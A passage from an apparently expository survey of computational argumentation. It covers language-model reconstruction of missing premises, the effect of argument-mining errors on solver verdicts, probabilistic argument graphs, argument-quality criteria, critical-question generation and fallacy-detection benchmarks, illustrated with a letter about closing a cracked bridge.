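2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning, which records who did what to what. Another program converts the graph into a formula made of small facts called atoms. "Engineers found cracks" becomes roughly agent(find, engineer) ∧ object(find, crack), where ∧ means "and".
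3. The pipeline turns each atom into a short phrase and each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If two embeddings are similar enough, it treats the atoms as the same. A separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, checks whether matched atoms are in fact opposites.
4. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of true and false values can make a formula true, tests the result.

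If φ stands for all the premises and ψ for the claim, the solver has three possible results:

- The premises entail the claim if φ ∧ ¬ψ can't be true.
- The premises contradict the claim if φ ∧ ψ can't be true.
- Otherwise, the relation is neutral.

The matching step allows for differences in wording. *Understanding Enthymemes in Deductive Argumentation Using Semantic Distance Measures* (Hunter, 2022) had already proposed something similar for pairs such as "dad" and "father". In the new papers, the pipeline treats "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as the same fact because their similarity is 0.85, above the example's threshold of 0.6. It treats walking and sleeping as opposites.

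The translation into logic loses some of the meaning. The graphs do not record tense, so "the supports are cracked" and "the supports were cracked" become the same formula, even though the objection about the repair depends entirely on the difference between them.

The formulas also contain only "and" and "not", and "not" appears only where a sentence is negated. A generated premise therefore adds facts rather than a rule such as c → u. Suppose the engineers' finding becomes x₁ ∧ x₂ and the generated sentence becomes x₃ ∧ x₄, where x₄ is the fact that the bridge is unsafe. The claim is also x₄. It passes the solver's check because x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ ¬x₄ can't be true. It would also pass if the engineers had found no cracks, because x₄ comes from the generated sentence alone.

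Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving the solver the generated sentences without the original premise and counting how many claims still follow. Neither paper reports such a check.

### What the March experiment found

For the March paper, Feng and Hunter used two collections in which every item comes with a right and a wrong missing premise. The first, ARCT, contains arguments. In one, somebody concludes that comment sections have not failed because they enjoy reading the comments under articles. The right premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, and the wrong one is that they always distract. The second, ANLI, contains short stories with a gap in the middle. In one, Jane teaches piano, and she spent the morning with coffee and a book. The right filler is that none of her students had a lesson that day. This filler explains an event rather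 than supporting a disputed claim, so ANLI only indirectly tests whether a system can fill gaps in arguments.

For each item, the language model also wrote two chains of one to three sentences, one leading to the claim and the other to its opposite or to something neutral. The table shows how often the solver reported that the claim followed when it was given no added premise, the right premise from the collection, or a chain written to support the claim. Each figure is based on 250 items.

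| Added premise | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Right premise from the collection | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated sentence | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Two generated sentences | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three generated sentences | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The top row should be close to zero, because a claim that already follows from the stated premise has no missing premise to supply. But the solver classified almost half of the ANLI claims as following with nothing added. The matching is evidently loose enough to connect many stated premises to their claims without the missing premise.

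The correct premises from the collections raised the figures by only about two percentage points, probably because the pipeline couldn't make use of them. The generated sentences may have done better because the prompt asked for short statements ending with the claim, which makes their atoms more likely to match it. The prompt also told the model not to repeat the claim, but models don't always follow such instructions. In the August experiment, Feng and Hunter discarded the last of six generated steps because it so often repeated the claim.

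With longer chains, the solver also became better at rejecting those that did not lead to the claim. Its F1 for cases in which the claim should not follow rose from 0.67 on both collections with the original premises to 0.72 on ARCT and 0.75 on ANLI with three generated sentences. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best matching thresholds for each condition using the same items they scored. They also state that the experiment compares fixed candidates and does not test how well a system finds missing premises on its own.

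### Explaining a relation or testing it

The August paper applies the pipeline to the microtexts, the short argumentative texts described earlier. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of statements, divided equally between support, attack and no relation, and counted support as entailment and attack as contradiction. With no added premises, the solver found the right label for 42.6 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. Adding one generated sentence raised the solver's result to about 51 per cent, and adding a chain of four raised it to 55.5 per cent.

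However, the language model received the correct label before it wrote anything. It had to show how the claim followed if the label was entailment, or how the premise contradicted the claim if the label was contradiction. It wrote nothing for unrelated pairs. The generated sentences therefore gave the solver information about the answer.

As the model wrote more steps for the contradictions and entailments, the share that the solver recognised rose from 31 to 52 per cent for contradictions and from 34 to 51 per cent for entailments. It stayed at 63 per cent for unrelated pairs. All the extra correct answers came from pairs for which the model had been told the relation, so the overall score of 55.5 per cent does not estimate how well the pipeline would recognise support and attack in a new text. Even with this help, the solver missed about half of the contradictions and half of the entailments.

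Feng and Hunter say that they aim to explain a known relation and leave detecting relations in plain text to later work. Explaining a known relation can be useful when a person has drawn the graph and wants to see which premises it leaves out, but it is much less safe with a mined graph. Suppose a mining program wrongly records the repair as support for closing the bridge. The language model could write that a bridge in need of repairs is near the end of its life, and the solver might then confirm the mistake. Giving the model wrong labels on purpose would show how often this happens. If the solver confirmed wrong labels as often as right ones, its confirmation would not be evidence that a label is right.

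In the March experiment, the model was given the endpoint of each chain, but it wrote chains in both directions for every item, and the solver had to tell them apart. This is a fairer test of the solver, and it also shows how easily a model can argue from the same premise toward a claim or away from it. A connecting premise is therefore weak evidence that an argument is good.

Another problem with the August paper is that it counts undercuts as contradictions. In the bridge letter, for example, the missing inspection does not contradict the statement that somebody repaired the cracks. To show a contradiction, the model would have to write a false premise, such as "a repair that nobody has inspected never took place". Undercuts are common in the microtexts, so this may account for some of the contradictions the solver missed.

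A stronger language model would probably write better premises, but it would not restore the tenses that the parser drops or turn a list of facts into a rule.

### Which premise did the speaker mean?

Several premises would complete the argument for closing the bridge:

- If engineers find cracks in two supports of a bridge, the city should close it.
- Any bridge with a cracked support is unsafe, and the city should close unsafe bridges.
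- Cracks like these usually make a bridge unsafe, and the city should not take the risk.

The first candidate just restates the step from the premise to the claim, and a premise like that can be written for any argument, however bad. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes this as a standard objection to judging reconstructions by validity alone. The second candidate is more informative but easy to refute, since some cracks are harmless. The third is easier to defend, but the writer may know nothing about different kinds of crack.

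A system can be charitable and choose the premise that repairs the argument with the least change. *Enthymemes* (2010) calls this by far the most popular view but rejects it as "mistaken in principle". Whether charity is appropriate depends on what the reconstruction is for. If the council wants to know whether there is a good case for closing the bridge, it should look for the strongest version of the argument. But charity can mislead a council that wants to know what the writer believes, since people sometimes leave a premise out because it is weak. A charitable program would replace that premise with a better one, hiding the flaw.

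The opposite mistake is to create a straw man by giving the speaker a premise that is easier to attack than anything they meant. An example in Feng and Hunter's August paper shows how this could happen. The stated premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. When the model added a single step, it wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is close to what most readers would assume. When it added a longer chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and damage people's health. Somebody could refute the point about decomposition without answering the original complaint, which may have been only that landfills smell. Mailly (2016), in *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision*, warns that a badly completed argument can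 add mistaken attacks like this to an argumentation framework.

*An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) proposes seven criteria for comparing candidate reconstructions of an argument, including whether the claim follows, whether the premises are consistent, whether any are unnecessary and how much of the original argument is kept. In one example, a speaker concludes that Bob is happy because he is wealthy, does research, makes others happy and seems to be loved. One reconstruction relies on the premise that researchers are generally happy, and another on the premise that giving and receiving love makes people happy. The criteria can identify the better-constructed argument, but the speaker may have meant a different one.

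The rest of the debate can provide better clues. *A Logic-Based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (David and Hunter, 2025) chooses the missing parts of all the arguments together, so that the supports and attacks in the graph make logical sense. For example, the objection about the repair suggests that the case for closure assumes the cracks are still there. But if a mining program produced the graph, the program's errors will also affect which premises the system chooses.

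### How far do people agree?

Pastor and Oostdijk studied how people fill in missing premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. At least three people annotated each tweet. They first decided whether either part was missing, then wrote it out. The completed argument had to be valid and follow a recognisable pattern of reasoning, which was meant to rule out trivial fillers. In one tweet, the writer concludes that a claim about vaccines was unproven because Birx, a former White House adviser, says so. The missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know.

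The annotators agreed moderately, even though they had trained for the task. Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts chance agreement much as kappa does. Alpha was 0.52 for whether anything was missing, and 0.45 when annotators also had to say whether the missing part was a premise or a conclusion. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, mainly because different people had annotated them.

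These figures cover only the labels, so annotators who agreed on a label may still have had different premises in mind. One tweet expressed outrage at the use of false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children. One annotator added the premise that using false data in this way is an outrage and calls for action, another wrote that manipulating data and suppressing scrutiny served an agenda of control, and a third thought nothing was missing. In an earlier collection of online debates, which Pastor and Oostdijk include in a comparison, different annotators' premises shared only 32 per cent of their words. This probably understates their agreement, since people can express the same premise in different words.

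People might agree more about the bridge letter than about the tweets, which were often angry or sarcastic. Annotators saw the tweets without the surrounding conversation and also had to decide whether each missing statement took a political position, because neutral ones did not count. Still, the results suggest that comparing a program's answer with a single reference answer is a poor way to grade how well it fills in premises.

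A program also has to notice that something is missing before it can fill the gap. Pastor and Oostdijk trained a small language model to do this. In a test on 149 tweets, it found 61 per cent of those with a missing part when trained on the annotators' majority votes, and 71 per cent when the training labels preserved their disagreements. The difference is only about five tweets, and the training method also changed in another way, so this is weak evidence that preserving disagreement helps.

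In a conversation, a system can ask what the speaker meant. *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2008) describes software agents that question each other when they receive an enthymeme they don't understand. The writer of a letter is usually not there to answer, so a system that reads the letter could instead keep several candidate premises, mark them as its own additions, and check whether each leads to the same verdict on the bridge.

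## How much do mining errors change the conclusion?

The calculations on the bridge letter so far used graphs that a person had drawn. A mined graph will usually contain mistakes. Mining programs are scored on the number of wrong links, but a council cares about wrong verdicts, and the two can differ a lot.

### From links to whole graphs

In the textbook test, Pirozelli and colleagues' system got 80.57 per cent of relations right. If a program has that accuracy on every link and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a graph with n links entirely right is 0.8057ⁿ.

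| Links in the graph | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 1% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. This system builds its graph outward from the main conclusion, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Mistakes then cluster in some graphs, leaving more of the others with none. With the same average accuracy, the share of five-link graphs without any mistake could range from 3 per cent, if the errors are spread as evenly as possible, to 81 per cent, if every graph is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

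If a program misses one attack in an argument graph, the conclusion may be reversed or stay the same, depending on which attack it misses. In Dung's version of the letter, the argument from the missing inspection attacks the argument from the repair, which attacks the argument for closure. If the program misses the attack on the closure argument, nothing else attacks that argument, and the grounded rule correctly accepts it. But if the program misses the attack on the repair argument, the grounded rule accepts the repair argument and wrongly rejects the closure.

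### Nine ways to get the letter wrong

In the graph of single statements, the missing inspection attacks the repair, the repair attacks the finding, and the finding supports the closure. A program can miss, reverse or mislabel any of these three links, which makes nine possible single errors.

The grounded rule needs whole arguments, so the statements have to be combined first. *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes, 2022) does this by merging all statements connected by support links. For the letter, this joins the finding and the closure into one argument and produces the same chain of three arguments as before. DF-QuAD can use the statements directly. With every base score at 0.5, it gives the closure a strength of 0.6875 on the correct graph.

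Each cell of the table shows whether the closure stands under the grounded rule, followed by its strength under DF-QuAD.

| Link with the error | Missing | Reversed | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inspection attacks repair | falls, 0.625 | falls, 0.625 | falls, 0.5625 |
| Repair attacks finding | stands, 0.75 | stands, 0.75 | falls, 0.8125 |
| Finding supports closure | stands, 0.50 | stands, 0.50 | falls, 0.3125 |

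Five of the nine errors reverse the grounded verdict. Three of the nine reverse the DF-QuAD verdict, if a claim needs a strength above 0.5 to count as accepted. Only one error, labeling the finding as an attack on the closure, reverses both. So the damage from an error depends heavily on the semantics, and a program's link score alone isn't enough to predict it.

Wrong labels are the most harmful errors in the table. All three reverse the grounded verdict, though not always for an obvious reason. If the program labels the repair as support for the finding, the repair becomes part of the case for closure. The missing inspection then attacks and defeats that whole case. Under DF-QuAD, the same error raises the closure's strength to 0.8125, because the repair now counts as another reason for closing the bridge.

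A wrong label moves the DF-QuAD result twice as far as a missing link does, because it reverses a statement's influence, while a missing link only removes it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) works through an online debate in which every argument starts at 0.5. One supporter raises an argument to 0.75 and one attacker lowers another to 0.25, so confusing the two labels would shift an argument by half the scale.

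Reversing a link has the same effect on the closure as missing it, because the intended target loses the link either way. In a larger graph, a reversed link could do more harm because it also affects a statement that it shouldn't. For example, if the repair attacks the missing inspection, the repair counts as a reason to think that an inspection took place.

Under DF-QuAD, an error's effect on the main claim depends on its distance from that claim. If an argument has base score b and a single attacker, a change in the attacker's strength changes the argument's strength by b times as much. For a single supporter, the factor is 1 − b. With every base score at 0.5, each step halves the error. Failing to detect the missing inspection's attack on the repair raises the repair's strength by 0.25, lowers the finding's by 0.125 and lowers the closure's by 0.0625. Under the grounded rule, errors do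 not shrink with distance, and the link farthest from the closure is the only one on which all three errors reverse the verdict.

Fading reduces the effect of distant errors, but also of distant objections that are real. Under the grounded rule, the closure is accepted only because of the missing inspection, yet under DF-QuAD the missing inspection adds just 0.0625 to the closure's strength. The choice between these rules is partly a choice between overreacting to mining errors and underreacting to good replies.

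Errors also tend to be biased in one direction. A program that labels unclear cases as support will miss objections, or count them as reasons in favour, more often than it reports objections that aren't there. Averaging over many debates would not cancel out this bias.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

A mining program's confidence usually varies from link to link, but the program often discards this information before the solver runs. *Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model twice how two statements are related, and a third time if the answers differ, then keeps the majority label. The solver therefore treats a relation chosen by two votes to one the same as one on which the first two answers agreed.

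A probabilistic argumentation framework represents uncertainty about the mined graph. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (Popescu and Wallner, 2024) studies a version in which each argument and each attack has a probability of being real. Any subset of the arguments, with any subset of the attacks between them, is a possible graph. The probability of a graph is the product of the probabilities of each argument and attack in it, multiplied by one minus the probability of each one left out. An attack counts as left out only if both of its arguments are present. The probability that an argument stands is the sum of the probabilities of the graphs in which it stands.

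Suppose the three arguments in the bridge letter are certain, but each of the two attacks is real with a probability of 0.8:

| Repair attacks case for closure | Missing inspection attacks repair | Probability | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | real | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | stands |
| real | not real | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | falls |
| not real | real | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | stands |
| not real | not real | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | stands |

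The closure stands with a probability of 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.84. This is well above the 0.64 chance that both attacks are real, because the closure also stands in two of the other three graphs. The calculation assumes that the engineers were right and that cracks in two supports are a good enough reason to close the bridge, so 0.84 is not the probability that the city should close it.

The result becomes less decisive as the chain of replies grows. Let q(n) be the probability that the main argument stands when there are n attacks in a single chain below it, each real with a probability of 0.8. The main argument falls only if the last attack in the chain is real and the argument making it stands, so:

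q(0) = 1 and q(n) = 1 − 0.8 × q(n − 1)

This gives a probability of 0.84 for two attacks, 0.74 for four and 0.60 for ten. If all ten attacks were certain, the main argument would stand. With very long chains the probability settles near 0.56, whether or not the main argument would stand in the full graph.

These numbers assume that each link has an 80 per cent chance of being real. An average accuracy of about 80 per cent does not establish that, since some links are obvious and others are guesses. The program needs calibrated confidence, so that about eight in ten of the links it rates at 0.8 are real. It also has to allow for links it may have missed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the missing inspection attacks the case for closure directly, the probability that the closure stands drops from 0.84 to about 0.76.

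The calculation also treats the two attacks as independent, which *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) describes as a strong assumption. In the letter, both attacks depend on how a program reads the sentence that begins with "Admittedly". If the attacks are always either both real or both unreal, the closure is certain to stand. If at least one of them is always real, the probability that it stands is 0.80. From the individual probabilities, we can only conclude that the answer lies between 0.80 and 1.

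Large graphs are also harder to analyse, because each uncertain attack doubles the number of possible graphs. Ten uncertain attacks allow 1,024 graphs, and twenty allow more than a million. Popescu and Wallner prove that finding the probability that an argument stands remains hard even when the attacks form no loops. The task is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Their program can solve a related task, finding the probability that a particular set of arguments can be accepted together, for some frameworks with up to 750 arguments, depending on how the attacks are arranged.

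If there are no trustworthy probabilities, a system can use an incomplete framework, which marks each argument or attack as certain or uncertain. It then checks whether a claim is accepted in all, some or none of the graphs that the uncertain parts allow. With both attacks uncertain, the closure is accepted in three of the four graphs, so it is possibly but not necessarily acceptable. This is less informative than a probability of 0.84, but it doesn't require making up probabilities for the attacks.

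It can also show which link a person should check. If somebody confirms that the missing inspection answers the repair, the closure stands whether or not the repair attacks it. Confirming the repair's attack on the closure would not settle the verdict, which would still depend on whether the missing inspection answers the repair.

**Several candidate graphs.** A system can also mine the same letter many times, run the solver on each graph and count the verdicts. The count shows how much the verdict depends on the run. If 17 of 20 graphs support the closure, the council learns more than it would from any one of them. However, a mistake that the model makes every time will appear in all 20, so the count doesn't measure how often the program is right.

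Candidate graphs can also come from different readers. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* treats a graph's probability as the chance that a particular person has that graph in mind. In *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences of Arguments*, Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2019) describe two train passengers who consider the same arguments about whether their train will be on time. Jack, who takes this train regularly, sees two arguments against its being on time and ignores a travel app that he has learned to distrust. Jill is new to the line and trusts the app, so she takes its forecast as support. She also thinks one of Jack's two objections is irrelevant.

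The arguments leave their conclusions unstated and each passenger fills them in differently, so neither graph is a mining error. Merging the two graphs could produce a verdict that neither passenger would accept. When graphs differ because readers interpret a text differently, a system should report a verdict for each reading. It should average only over its own uncertainty about what the text contains.

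### What happens when a solver runs on mined relations

Few experiments have tested how much mining errors change the conclusion, and fewer still have compared a solver's verdicts on mined relations with its verdicts on correct ones. Cabrio and Villata (2012) made that comparison in *Combining Textual Entailment and Argumentation Theory for Supporting Online Debates Interactions*, an early experiment with debates from Debatepedia. Their language program correctly labelled 67 per cent of 100 argument pairs from ten debates as support or attack, while a simple method that counted shared words got 62 per cent right. Their companion paper, *Natural Language Arguments*, shows that the program recognised 72 per cent of the supports but only 60 per cent of the attacks.

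They then ran the solver once with the program's labels and once with the correct ones. Of the arguments the solver accepted with the program's labels, 74 per cent were also accepted with the correct labels. Using the program's labels, the solver accepted 76 per cent of the arguments it should have accepted. Overall, the two runs agreed on 75 per cent of arguments.

The debates averaged ten links each. If the program labelled each link with 67 per cent accuracy and its errors were independent, only about 2 per cent of ten-link graphs would be entirely right, so many verdicts were evidently right despite errors elsewhere in the graph. But the 75 per cent figure covers all the arguments in a debate, and neither paper gives a separate score for the main one. Nor does either report how often a trivial rule, such as accepting every argument, would have been right. And since people had already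 chosen which arguments to pair, the program could not miss a link or reverse one. The experiment therefore shows only the effect of wrong labels, and the program it used is now very old.

Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues avoided mining errors by using argument graphs annotated by hand. They tried to predict which side a jury had judged stronger in 29 debates from a Catalan university tournament. In one method, a solver found the acceptable arguments, and the side with more of them was the predicted winner. Weighted F1, which averages the scores for the two outcomes according to how common each is, was 0.48 or 0.53, depending on which semantics defined acceptability. Random guessing scored 0.55. The best result, 0.64, came from a neural network that also used the wording of the arguments the solver had accepted.

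Each test used only six debates, repeated over three runs, so the differences are uncertain. Still, the solver did no better than guessing even with human annotations, so better mining would not have been enough. The researchers note that a jury also considers factors such as fluency, which an argument graph leaves out. The number of acceptable arguments is also a crude measure, since one decisive objection can matter more than ten minor points.

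People's judgments may also differ from a solver's results for reasons other than style. Hunter and colleagues describe an earlier study with two short scenarios. In one, the more accurate of two weather forecasters predicts a dry day, but a newspaper reports that this forecaster has cut its budget for forecasts. In the other, a recommended mechanic warns that a used car needs a lot of work, but a friend says the mechanic made unnecessary repairs to the friend's car. The scenarios have the same formal structure, but people judged them differently. A solver that uses only the structure must treat them alike, so it can't match people's judgments on both, even with perfect graphs.

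Bhargava and colleagues tested a complete pipeline on discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Language models split each discussion into short statements and labelled the relations between them. The pipeline then used a gradual semantics to calculate how much the replies changed the strength of the original opinion. If the strength changed by at least 0.3, the pipeline predicted that the poster had changed their mind.

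On 384 discussions, the best version had an AUC of 0.56. AUC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen discussion in which the poster was persuaded higher than one in which the poster was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple statistical model using four counts, such as the number of direct attacks on the opinion, reached 0.59. The task seems hard in general, since two language models that predicted the outcomes without a solver scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

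The researchers found two common causes of failure. In some discussions, supports were so numerous that they outweighed the attacks, and tripling the weight of every attack helped only a little. In others, attacks at the end of long chains had almost no effect on the main opinion, as in the DF-QuAD calculation above. Without correct graphs for comparison, the experiment can't show how many failures came from mining errors. Failures could also occur because the semantics are unsuitable or because people change their minds for reasons that no argument graph records.

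*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a robustness test with recent models. Six language models were given 300 debates written by other models, and each scored how strongly each argument in a debate attacked every other. A fixed formula then ranked the arguments, lowering an argument for attacks on it and raising it for attacks on its attackers. Rankings based on the six models' scores agreed with a Kendall's tau of about 0.62, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. When the models ranked the arguments directly from the text, tau was about 0.3.

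Models with similar attack scores tended to produce similar rankings, though with considerable scatter. Differences between graphs therefore affect the conclusion, but moderate differences need not change it much. One likely reason is that each argument had 19 or 39 incoming scores, so errors on single links could average out. The rankings closely followed the total amount of attack on each argument. In the bridge letter, by contrast, the verdict can depend on one attack.

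The graphs also looked less alike when the researchers kept only attacks with scores above 0.6. A Dung-style solver requires each attack to be either present or absent, so it might not benefit from the stability that the graded scores provided.

Agreement between the models doesn't show that they are accurate, because all six could share a mistake. As a partial check, Misra and colleagues used 152 pairs from a debate website, each with a point and the counterpoint that the site's editors had written. The models usually gave the editors' counterpoint a higher attack score than other arguments on the page. But it had the highest score only 23 per cent of the time, and was among the top five 67 per cent of the time. Some of the higher-scoring arguments may also have been genuine objections, so these figures don't give an error rate.

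To measure how mining errors affect verdicts, researchers would need to run one solver on both human-drawn and mined graphs of the same texts, then record which kinds of error changed the result. Cabrio and Villata did this for labels in 2012, but none of the later experiments described here repeats it with a modern mining program.

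## Can a system tell a good argument from a bad one?

A solver can accept a bad argument even when the graph is perfect. Suppose an inspector did check the repaired bridge in June and found it sound, but nobody in the debate knows this. The argument from the missing inspection then has no attackers, so Dung's rules accept it, and the case for closure depends on a falsehood. A solver can also reject a good argument if somebody falsely replies that the engineers never visited the bridge and nobody answers. An acceptability semantics only determines which arguments survive the objections in the graph, so the result depends on who took part in the debate and what they knew.

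### What makes an argument good

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument quality going back to Aristotle. The standard logical test is cogency, which has three conditions:

- The premises are acceptable, meaning that it is rational to believe them. The claim that nobody has inspected the repair fails this condition for anyone who knows about the June inspection.
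- The premises are relevant, meaning that they count for or against the claim. The colour of the bridge may be beyond dispute, but it has no bearing on whether to close it.
- The premises are sufficient, meaning that together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. Two hairline cracks might be relevant to closing a bridge without being enough to justify it.

A support arrow in a mined graph records, at most, that the writer treated a premise as relevant. It contains no information about the other two conditions.

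Cogency is the logical side of quality. Rhetorical quality is how well an argument persuades its audience, which also depends on clarity, emotional appeal and the writer's credibility. A story about a frightened child on the bridge could make the letter more persuasive without making it more cogent. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps settle the disagreement in a way its audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections. The letter answers the point about the repair but not the one about the ambulances.

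Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 short arguments from debate websites on 15 aspects of quality, from 1 to 3. For the two annotators who agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for cogency and 0.51 for overall quality. All three gave the same cogency score to 40 per cent of the texts, and at least two agreed on 92 per cent. However, because they rarely gave the top score, random scores in the same proportions as the final ones would produce such a majority about 90 per cent of the time.

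The annotators also had trouble distinguishing the three sides. Their scores for cogency and persuasiveness correlated at 0.81, so a program trained on these scores could easily learn to reward persuasive writing instead of the sound reasoning its developers wanted.

### Asking the right questions

Argument schemes make the test more specific. These are the patterns of reasoning that Walton and his co-authors catalogued, about sixty in all. Each comes with critical questions, which probe the places where the pattern tends to fail. In *On a Razor's Edge* (2014), Walton uses one of these schemes to evaluate arguments from expert opinion. In outline, it runs:

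1. The source is an expert in a certain field.
2. The source asserts a statement.
3. The statement belongs to that field.
4. So the statement is plausibly true.

The bridge letter relies on this scheme when it cites the engineers. Its six critical questions could become:

| Critical question | For the bridge |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | Are these qualified engineers with a good record? |
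| Is the source an expert in the right field? | Do they work on bridges, or on drains? |
| What exactly did the source assert? | Did they call the bridge unsafe, or only report cracks? |
| Is the source trustworthy? | Does their firm hope to build the replacement? |
| Do other experts agree? | Did the engineers who planned the repair take the same view? |
| Does the source have evidence? | Did they measure the cracks, or look at them from the bank? |

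The letter is weak on the third question because it mentions only cracks. It is also weak on the second if the writer wants to use the engineers' authority to justify the closure itself. Engineers can say whether a bridge is unsafe, but whether to close it also depends on traffic, money and ambulances.

In one version of this approach, asking a critical question suspends the argument until somebody answers the question. If a system applied this rule to every question, anyone could block an argument just by asking one. A system therefore also needs a rule about which questions require some evidence before they count.

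Recent systems use language models to apply the schemes. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a judge model that matches an argument about a moral dilemma to one of 13 schemes, then rewrites that scheme's questions to fit the case without adding facts. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, bases part of its score on the share of applicable questions that an argument answers. A simple share can mislead, though, because an argument that answers five of the six questions in the table scores 83 per cent even if the unanswered one is whether the engineers called the bridge unsafe.

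### How well do models ask them?

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 shared task, a contest in which 13 teams worked on the same problem with the same data. Each system read a passage from a debate and wrote three critical questions about it. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, and each useful question earned a third of a point. Questions that were too general, or that introduced ideas the speaker never mentioned, earned nothing.

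To score a question, a program looked for the most similar one in a set that journalists and fact-checkers had already labelled, and copied its label. If a question had no close match, the organisers labelled it by hand. The hand labelling changed the ranking. The eventual winner had an automatic score of only 50.0, behind another team's 61.8, because many of the winner's useful questions were not in the reference set.

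The winning team used GPT-4o to write eight candidate questions for each passage and choose three. The test had only 34 passages, so each system's score was based on 102 questions. The winner had 69 useful questions (67.6 per cent), compared with 54 (52.9 per cent) and 45 (44.1 per cent) for two models that the organisers ran with a basic prompt.

Three of the four best teams reported that argument schemes helped. Two other teams dropped them because they helped too little, and one of these found that schemes made its questions rigid. The winners therefore used schemes for only half of their candidate questions. Common mistakes included asking questions that supported the speaker's case. When Hillary Clinton referred to a trade agreement without naming it, many systems made up which one she meant.

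Recognising a good question is also a different skill from writing one. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. The models' agreement with human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1, while two human annotators had reached 0.54 on similar questions. When Claude only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled, kappa rose to 0.57. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But even with a perfect set of questions, nobody can evaluate the letter without finding out what the engineers wrote and whom they work for.

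### Detecting fallacies

A fallacy often has the same form as a good argument but fails one of its critical questions. For example, an appeal to authority is reasonable when it cites an engineer about cracks but fallacious when it cites a talk-show host. A fallacy detector should therefore judge whether an argument uses a scheme properly, but it could score well on many tests just by recognising the scheme.

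Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, examined 183 fallacy-free examples from four collections used to test fallacy detectors. Only three were sound arguments built on the same scheme as one of the fallacies. Most of the rest were other kinds of argument, bare opinions, or remarks that were not arguments. A detector that flagged every appeal to an expert as a fallacy, sound or not, would therefore make few mistakes on such a collection.

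Singh and colleagues used a language model to write the missing examples, such as a sound appeal to a real expert on the same topic as a fallacious one. They then measured how often detectors wrongly flagged them:

| Detector | False alarms on the original examples | False alarms on sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on fallacies | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
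| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Some of the new examples might have been fallacious, so three people checked a sample of 72 and judged 67 to be sound. The fine-tuned model still flagged 57 per cent of the sound examples from the main collection as fallacious.

As a control, the researchers wrote arguments on the same topics that used a different scheme. The fine-tuned model gave 86 per cent of these the label for their own scheme and 0.4 per cent the label of the original fallacy. This is good evidence that the model was sorting arguments by scheme. The larger models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Sonnet 5 and Qwen.

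For the three larger models, the rise in false alarms depended on the prompt. The prompt used for the table asked them to name a fallacy or answer that there was none. When they only had to decide whether an argument was fallacious, all three flagged the new examples less often than the original ones. The models answered without first reasoning in writing, so the results don't show the best such models can do.

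Better training examples can reduce false alarms. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh trained a detector on 703 extra pairs of nearly identical arguments, with one valid and one fallacious argument in each pair. The false alarm rate on a set of Reddit texts fell from 64 to 26.7 per cent.

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), another shared task, included sound arguments that people could easily mistake for fallacies. In the official results (Touché, 2026), the best system had a macro F1 of 0.81. It missed 22 per cent of the fallacies and flagged 17 per cent of the sound arguments as fallacies.

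The best score in a separate ranking is 0.96, but a person or program that knew the correct labels had rewritten the texts it used. In one example, a Reddit user dismisses Honda after trouble with two cars, and the rewritten version adds "That's all the proof anyone needs". A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 on the rewritten texts, higher than any system scored on the originals, so the rewriting probably revealed many of the labels.

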